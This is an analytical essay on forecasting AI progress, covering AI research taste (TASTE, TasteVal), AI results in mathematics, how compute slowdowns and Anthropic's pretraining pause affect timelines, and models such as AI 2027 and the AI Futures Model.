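A Researcher in TasteVal can propose a poor experiment, see the score and try something else. But research leaders often have to choose between proposals before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined that skill in AI safety, where many questions have no agreed measure of success.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher's scores would favour the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

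The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers in 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Opus 5 did about as well as the experts on four of the TasteVal tasks.

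Part of the problem may be how the test presents the proposals. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models' judgments depended too much on how directly each one answered it.

TASTE also scores models on how often they agree with people, whereas TasteVal scores them against experimental results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, on a broader set of comparisons than the final 92. The low TASTE scores are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than they appear.

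Another test makes it less likely that the models are finding good ideas that people overlook. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published by human researchers in 2026. The proposals covered the same problems and general methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This result again depends on expert opinion, and experts can be slow to recognise an unusual idea, but we would not expect it from a model with superhuman taste.

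AI does far better in safety research when it can measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measured, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced these failures in small open models while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and they beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

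### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can have important ideas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

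Counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, can come from a long search without much insight, but they appear to be a minority of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, in the results that OpenAI released in October.

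For that release, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model got results on 372, fully solving about 230 and settling special cases of another hundred. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not published data on the problems its model failed to solve. Data on those failures would help show what kinds of idea the model still cannot find.

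The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a better test of originality than any count. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November. His own account, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and found the real setting that resembled it. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he credits it with a step he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

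This goes well beyond carrying out instructions. Still, a person chose the starting point and the problem, which had been famous for more than 150 years. A researcher looking for the next learning method doesn't have a statement like that to prove.

### Slower progress in algorithms

Results in other fields are less consistent. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR found in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated most clearly. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had disclosed 39 flaws that year by early August, including at least 18 found by AI, compared with six in all of 2025. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly.

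Their records of algorithmic progress on seven problems, such as training small networks, compressing text and playing chess, showed no clear acceleration. AI had contributed five of the records for training nanoGPT, but these made up a fairly small part of the overall gain.

One of the seven has since changed. The number of operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω. Six human improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.3737 to 2.3713. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined.

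Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computing that AI needs, but the new method doesn't make AI cheaper yet. According to a summary quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people or other AI systems understand them.

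The matrix record is also the only one of the seven that depends on a mathematical proof. Testing the others means running a program and seeing how well it does. These tests can be very quick. The image-recognition record for CIFAR-10, for example, involves training a network for about two seconds. Quick testing alone therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will speed up discovery.

Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations. People may have spent less on AI for these problems than for finding security flaws, or the problems may suit AI less well. Companies may also keep their best discoveries secret, which seems likely because an efficient algorithm is worth so much money. Some have announced modest gains so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

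### From theorems to learning methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof, arguing that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI considers this possible, because the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models resembles proving theorems. But it also says this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

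Developers can test a learning method, so Yudkowsky's argument seems to apply. But the price of each test matters a lot. If a fraction *p* of the candidates work, finding one takes an average of 1/*p* tests. OpenAI's model got results on about one problem in 11, which was excellent because its failures cost so little. If one promising learning method in 11 works and each test is a $10 million training run, a success costs an average of $110 million. If each run takes a month and researchers do them in sequence, a success also takes an average of 11 months. An AI with enough taste to choose candidates that work half the time would need an average of only two runs.

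Small experiments could rule out most of the bad candidates first. They would have shown the transformer's promise, since it needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM even in the tiny networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained. But they can miss a method whose advantage appears only at scale. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency grows as *C*^0.3, where *C* is the compute. A researcher who ran only the small test would reject the new method, even though it would match the old one at ten times the compute and be about four times as efficient at a thousand times.

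Testing at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend would help, because the gap would narrow as the tests got larger. But this works only if the trend continues and the ability can appear in a small model at all. Training a reasoning model, for example, requires a language model that can already solve some of the training problems by chance. A much weaker model would have produced almost no correct answers to reward.

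An AI that could predict the results of experiments would avoid many of these costs. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they will not close 90% of it until October 2030. That is much slower progress than that of the compute multiplier, which doubles every three months. The experiments were also small and similar to ones the models had just seen, and it is presumably harder to predict from scratch how a new method will behave at a thousand times the scale.

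### Is the gap between clear and open-ended tasks growing?

The step from theorems to learning methods is part of a wider dispute. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their CRUX project, Kapoor and colleagues instead asked agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

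Other evidence supports this. Naam found that AI falls short of the popular forecasts on real work, and the gap is growing every month. If AI's recent progress comes from training on problems with checkable answers, it makes sense that its abilities on those problems would grow fastest.

The best evidence against a growing gap comes from TasteVal. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by about 59%, from 0.14 to 0.057, and Opus 5.0's fell by about 52%, from 1.12 to 0.54, so the newer model didn't lose a larger share. The experts had done only the clear versions, so a fair comparison on the messy tasks would probably favour the models more.

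The models also built their own tests to make up for the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test contained. A large part of the critics' case against automated research is that AI can't turn a vague goal into something measurable, and here the newer model did this better.

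Two models and four tasks are a very small sample, and neither drop was statistically significant. Even the messy tasks had a well-defined problem, while a CRUX agent had to decide far more for itself. But Kapoor and colleagues have so far published only their first results, and one round of rejected papers can't show whether a gap is growing. AI companies also need open-ended research less than universities do, because a method that improves their next model is useful to them even if reviewers find the paper uninteresting.

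The disagreement over when a breakthrough will come is about how much of the measured gain in taste carries over to the search for deep ideas. If people would find a certain kind of missing idea every five years on average, the median wait for one is 3.5 years. That wait stays the same if none of the gain carries over. It falls to 1.5 years if AI directs the whole search and Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applies in full, and to about seven months if the multiplier also keeps doubling every three months.

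## What happens if spending on computing stops growing?

If compute grows more slowly, a sufficiently large training run becomes affordable later. Researchers may also take longer to find any missing ideas because they can run fewer experiments. This limit applies to AI-assisted research too, since even an AI with excellent research taste needs chips to test its ideas.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

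Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how large this effect could be. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes about half the time. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. For *A* they use the idea production function with its exponents λ and β, but with experiment compute *E* as the only research input. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* therefore settles at λ/β times that of *E*. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

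growth rate of *Y* = ε × (growth rate of *C* + (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that doubles every year is growing half as fast as compute that quadruples. If companies keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, λ/β is 1, and ε is 0.45, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues measured. Algorithms then also improve fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold and the time horizon grows by a factor of 16^0.45, or about 3.5. The horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the doubling time rises to 13 months. It would rise only to nine months if algorithms kept improving fourfold a year, so much of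 the slowdown comes from having less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms.

If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. With λ and β both equal to 1, efficiency gains that used to take two years would take almost 11. This is an extreme case, because chips keep getting better even when budgets are flat.

### Does compute really drive the algorithms?

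To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same training methods. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the assumption that ε is roughly constant. The comparison does not test the more controversial assumption that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

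The historical trends can't settle that either, because the number of researchers grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, as did compute and time horizons. Anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit the data about as well. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, using figures for OpenAI, and found that halving compute growth would then slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

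The model excludes any acceleration from AI labour. If experiments are the only research input, a million AI researchers working on the same chips achieve no more than a thousand would. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until AI starts to speed up AI research, if it ever does.

### Delays of two to seven years

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as the news site The Information reported them in September 2025. They assumed that a dollar would keep buying more compute at the historical rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The delays are relative to a forecast in which the old pace continues:

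| Task length | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if extra compute helps less and less | 50% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2029, a milestone that would have arrived two years later takes four years instead, and one that would have arrived five years later takes ten. A milestone that AI reaches before 2029 isn't delayed. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast time horizons grow before the slowdown.

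### Progress without faster compute growth

Time horizons have grown much faster than the model assumed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates from METR's updated data that they have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or about tenfold a year. Growth in compute did not speed up to match. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that the doubling time is now four months and that the best models can do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If that trend continues, models will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection would have much effect.

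The most likely explanation is reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. It raised capability a lot while using little of the training budget. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of training its R1 model. OpenAI's data also support this explanation. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* covers a graph of how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. These predictions barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that the graph is based on a small amount of test data.

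An idea can therefore raise capability for a while without faster growth in compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues' equations don't allow for. But part of this gain can happen only once. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without increasing its total compute, while one that already uses half can only double it. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute, so the amount used for it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

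For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would have left them about ten times longer than on the old trend, or roughly two years ahead of it. Growth had not slowed by October 2026. Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models have also been improving quickly at predicting text again, so progress now comes from two sources at once.

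### Why growth may slow around 2030

80,000 Hours expects the current growth in compute and research staff to last until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030. Money is one limit. Several companies can already afford clusters that could train a model using 100 times the compute that GPT-4 used. Another hundredfold increase would take trillions of dollars, comparable to what countries invested in railways during the industrial revolution. Companies could raise that much only if AI revenue also reached trillions.

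Chips may be a harder limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and for years it could supply more of them by making fewer chips for phones. AI already takes about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with threefold now. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, two years' worth of progress would then take more than five years.

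Electricity and people could run short too. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need at least 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and any company that kept hiring at that rate would soon run out of suitable people.

Construction time slows growth even when money is available. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one, so these delays accumulate. If OpenAI's 2025 trend continued,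 it would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

None of these limits is fixed. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested about $150 billion in the past five years, which is little compared with the revenue AI companies hope for. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. But companies would have to overcome several limits at once to keep tripling their compute.

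### Why the yearly chance would peak and then fall

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and ten billion times as much, and considers every factor of ten in that range equally likely to contain the answer. From the start of 2027, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so each year covers one-tenth of the range. After 2030, growth slows, and each factor of ten takes three years.

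| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance during 2031, if it hasn't arrived before | 17% | 6% |
| 50% chance of arrival by the end of | 2031 | 2033 |
| 90% chance of arrival by the end of | 2035 | 2045 |

The yearly chance rises to 14% in 2030 as the forecaster rules out lower requirements, then drops to 6%. The slowdown delays the median by only two years but the 90% date by ten. This somewhat supports forecasts that combine a real chance of very early arrival with a long tail of late dates. 80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for other outcomes, including much later arrival. It says these numbers could easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

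Forecasters who think the main obstacle is a missing breakthrough should expect a smaller drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after 2030 than those who think everything depends on scale. If each researcher has the same chance of finding the breakthrough every year, the yearly chance of finding it stays at its peak when the workforce stops growing. It falls only if researchers lose access to compute, leave the field, or have already tried the most promising approaches.

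### Is the slowdown already visible?

In 2026, the supply of chips grew more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with fivefold for training compute. Developers can make up the difference by giving training a larger share of their chips, but a share that doubles every year goes from 10% to 80% in three years and then has almost no room left to grow.

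The evidence on revenue is mixed. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies were making about $100 billion a year in revenue at the end of September 2026, and that growth had accelerated from threefold in 2024 to 5.5-fold in 2026. Continued growth at that rate would pay for enormous data centres. But in November the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis cut their forecasts of spending on AI chips, partly because the leading companies were adding revenue more slowly. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) also attributes the cut to tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

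SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI accelerators for 2028 to 2030 by 28% to 41%, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026). The cuts mostly reflect lower chip prices rather than fewer chips, so they overstate the loss of compute. Spending still rises in the new forecast, from $627 billion in 2027 to $923 billion in 2030, but only by about 14% a year. If chips also improve by 30% a year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.5-fold a year, the same rate that 80,000 Hours derived from ASML's capacity.

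Companies also depend more on borrowed money. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at over $500 billion. Lenders have become more cautious about firms that rely on outside funding, such as the data-centre company CoreWeave. Research is especially exposed to this caution because it doesn't pay for itself straight away. In the first half of 2026, only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to paid use of its models. The rest went to training, research, free users and other purposes.

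Data-centre construction slowed briefly. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More Than a Year* reports that American developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-biggest month on record. Projects totalling 58 gigawatts are under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating.

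Local opposition is more likely to matter later. After the November elections, nine states with 41% of the country's planned data centre capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres. Most of the pledges affect projects that haven't been started. Because large data centres take years to build, the pledges would affect the supply of compute mainly towards the end of the decade, when the other limits are also likely to tighten.

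### Can AI research make up for fewer chips?

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that this won't happen. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speedup from AI was already five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI automates AI research in 2027, which they now think is likely, a chip shortage in 2030 would come too late to prevent it.

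If automation takes longer, AI has to keep getting more useful to offset the slowdown. Suppose growth in experiment compute drops from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. By Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by 1.8 in the first year, and by another 1.8 in each year after that, to make up for the slower growth. Even then, training runs would grow more slowly, so algorithms would have to improve faster than before to keep effective compute growing at its old rate.

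The supply of AI labour can grow faster than raw computing power. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) summarises Epoch AI estimates that the peak computing power of all installed AI chips rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which matters a lot for agents. Epoch AI expects this advantage to shrink, because Nvidia's latest generation ran agents eight times as well as an older one, but the next should run them only about 2.2 times as well as the latest.

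### Why a six-week delay costs only days

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

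The AI Futures Project estimates a far smaller effect on what AI can do. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and AI agents can keep running experiments, improving algorithms and giving existing models further training, so the postponed run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it six weeks later loses 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. Stopping all research for six weeks would set progress back by nearly the full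 six weeks.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same problem with any limit that applies only to pretraining. Companies would accumulate better algorithms without using them, and could catch up quickly once the limit ended. Existing models might even be good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through further training alone.

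Repeated delays have a larger effect. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. If the wait were the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes requiring by law, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent support.

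The two-to-three-day estimate also covers only the postponed training run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, the loss of their research could delay progress for much longer than the six-week wait.

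## How do current two-stage models combine these parts?

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of Anthropic's delays with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that combines compute, coding and research taste. The model's basic idea comes from Tom Davidson, who in 2023 added AI-assisted research to a forecast of computing cost.

### Davidson adds a feedback loop

In Cotra's biological anchors report, algorithms improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how good AI already is. Davidson kept her method of estimating how much effective compute is needed, but let AI speed up the research along the way. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided the research behind AI software and chips into many tasks, then estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of them and how much to do them all.

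At each small step of his simulation, effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for AI workers and for experiments, determines how much research gets done. An idea production function converts the research into more efficient software, which raises effective compute for the next step.

Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20% of them, and people working alone would increase effective compute tenfold every year. They would close the gap in four years. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.25 during the first tenfold increase, then by factors of 1.5, 2 and 4 during the next three, closing the gap takes 2.2 years. Most of the time saved comes late, when AI does most of the work.

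*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that this loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. With Davidson's preferred settings, the date was 2040. Epoch AI later built a similar model called GATE, which gives 2034 with its median settings.

### AI 2027 splits the forecast in two

Davidson still estimated the compute requirement by comparison with the brain. By 2025 forecasters could measure how well AI did at software tasks, and the AI Futures Project used those measurements for its scenario *AI 2027*, published that April. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that hardly anyone had worked through such a future from start to finish, and that a concrete story would give other people something to disagree with.

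The group made separate forecasts for the time before and after AI takes over coding. The dividing line was the superhuman coder (SC), an earlier and slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder milestone. Under the definition in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company has an SC when 5% of its compute is enough to run 30 AI coders for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One method of forecasting when the SC would arrive extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length of task that an SC would need to handle, allowing for AI to speed up progress somewhat along the way.

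AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* then assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long people without AI would take to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It gives a 15% chance that this would take no time, because the first SC might already be an SAR. Otherwise, its median is four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. It also estimates that algorithmic progress would be five times as fast with an SC.

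Dividing four years by five gives about ten months, but the multiplier rises as AI improves. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, from 5 to, say, 25, the four years shrink to about five months. The forecast is short because it divides a fairly ordinary amount of human research time by a large number. According to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, people in the scenario contribute nothing to AI research by June 2027, and by September progress is 50 times as fast as in 2025.

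Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and that his median had moved to 2028 during the writing. Others on the team had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, so the scenario was closer to an 80th-percentile case for speed. Many readers took 2027 to be the group's median, but a most likely year can come well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

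### What was wrong with the first version?

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model that questioned, among other things, its assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The starting point and the required task length then have little effect on the forecast date. The forecasters defend the assumption by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is a reason to expect such growth at some point, but it doesn't show that it has begun.

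The forecasters first replied that the critique did not overturn their main conclusion, that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. They later added that changes made in response might move their median a lot. With Lifland's median settings, the earlier model gave January 2027 for the SC, and the one that replaced it in December 2025 gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

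| Change to the model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | About 1 year later |

The largest change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The forecasters had unknowingly assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so in the old model, AI that permanently doubled researchers' output would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. They also found a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the SC.

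These corrections accounted for much more of the delay than new evidence about AI did. A forecast can therefore move by years even when nothing in the world has changed, which is a good reason to distrust the exact date from any such model, including the new one.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model uses one set of equations before and after AI takes over coding. It starts with effective compute, and in the August 2026 version the forecasters convert this into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the leading model's score at 161 points, growing by 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points.

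The next part is **coding automation**. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's upper limit slightly above 100%, because a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some coding to people. Three numbers determine the curve: how much AI speeds up coding today, how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In December the forecasters took the last number from METR's time horizons.

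**Experiment compute** limits how far faster coding can speed up research. The model calculates how many experiments a company can run from its coding labour and the chips available for experiments. The forecasters' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, so they are very unsure how much an Automated Coder would help by itself.

**Research taste** determines how much a company learns from each experiment. In August, Lifland estimated that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher at the same company. Taste improves with effective compute. The forecasters first estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. Lifland raised that rate in August after early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests research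 taste.

Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each. If faster coding triples the number of experiments and better research taste doubles the value of each, effort rises sixfold. An idea production function then turns effort into more efficient software, with diminishing returns.

The forecasters added **retraining time** in August. In their original forecasting model, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. In reality the company has to train a new AI model with it, so the forecasters now simulate the leading AI model's training run. This makes the fastest accelerations less likely and lets them estimate the effect of policies that delay training.

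The simulation records when AI reaches each milestone, including the Automated Coder, the SAR, TED-AI, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. The superintelligent AI researcher's lead over a company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has to pass a similar test in nearly all mental work. The forecasters call their conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

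The pace of progress after the SAR depends mostly on whether taste improves quickly enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. In the December model's median case, with only taste improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. Growing compute can still speed up progress in the simulations where doublings did not get faster.

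### Where is the missing breakthrough?

None of these equations represents breakthroughs separately. The forecasters fit software progress to past years, so past breakthroughs are included in a smooth rate of growth. That curve may work well if the next necessary idea arrives on a similar schedule. If the idea arrives late, AI could reach the effective compute at which the model predicts an Automated Coder and still be unable to replace human coders.

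Kokotajlo considered modelling new paradigms directly, as a yearly chance that the slope of the time-horizon trend changes, but the published model doesn't include this. Instead, he and his colleagues adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In December, Lifland delayed his median by about a year and a half and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median but raised the probability of both very early and very late arrival, including a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

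Like Greenblatt, Kokotajlo doubted that automating AI research required human-level continual learning or data efficiency. A company could learn from thousands of deployed agents at once, update its model often, and quickly build practice tasks for whatever the model couldn't do. In his forecast, most of the missing ideas are therefore found during the fast stage, when even a hard problem takes little calendar time.

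His colleague Brendan Halstead made a more explicit correction in August. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model seemed too confident. This is about the same as adding a 10 to 15% chance that something the model leaves out prevents arrival by those dates.

A reader who takes missing ideas more seriously can make a larger correction. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by some year. The reader thinks there is a 25% chance that an idea is missing and, if so, a 30% chance that somebody finds it in time. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% × 60%, or about 50%. If the reader is 75% sure that an idea is missing, the overall chance falls to about 29%. The model has no parameter for this belief, so two people can agree on every setting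 and still have forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

### Forecasting from uplift

METR's time horizons were a weak basis for the coding part of the model. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that every task can be scored by a computer, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for estimating task lengths by timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. Nor does anyone know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years.

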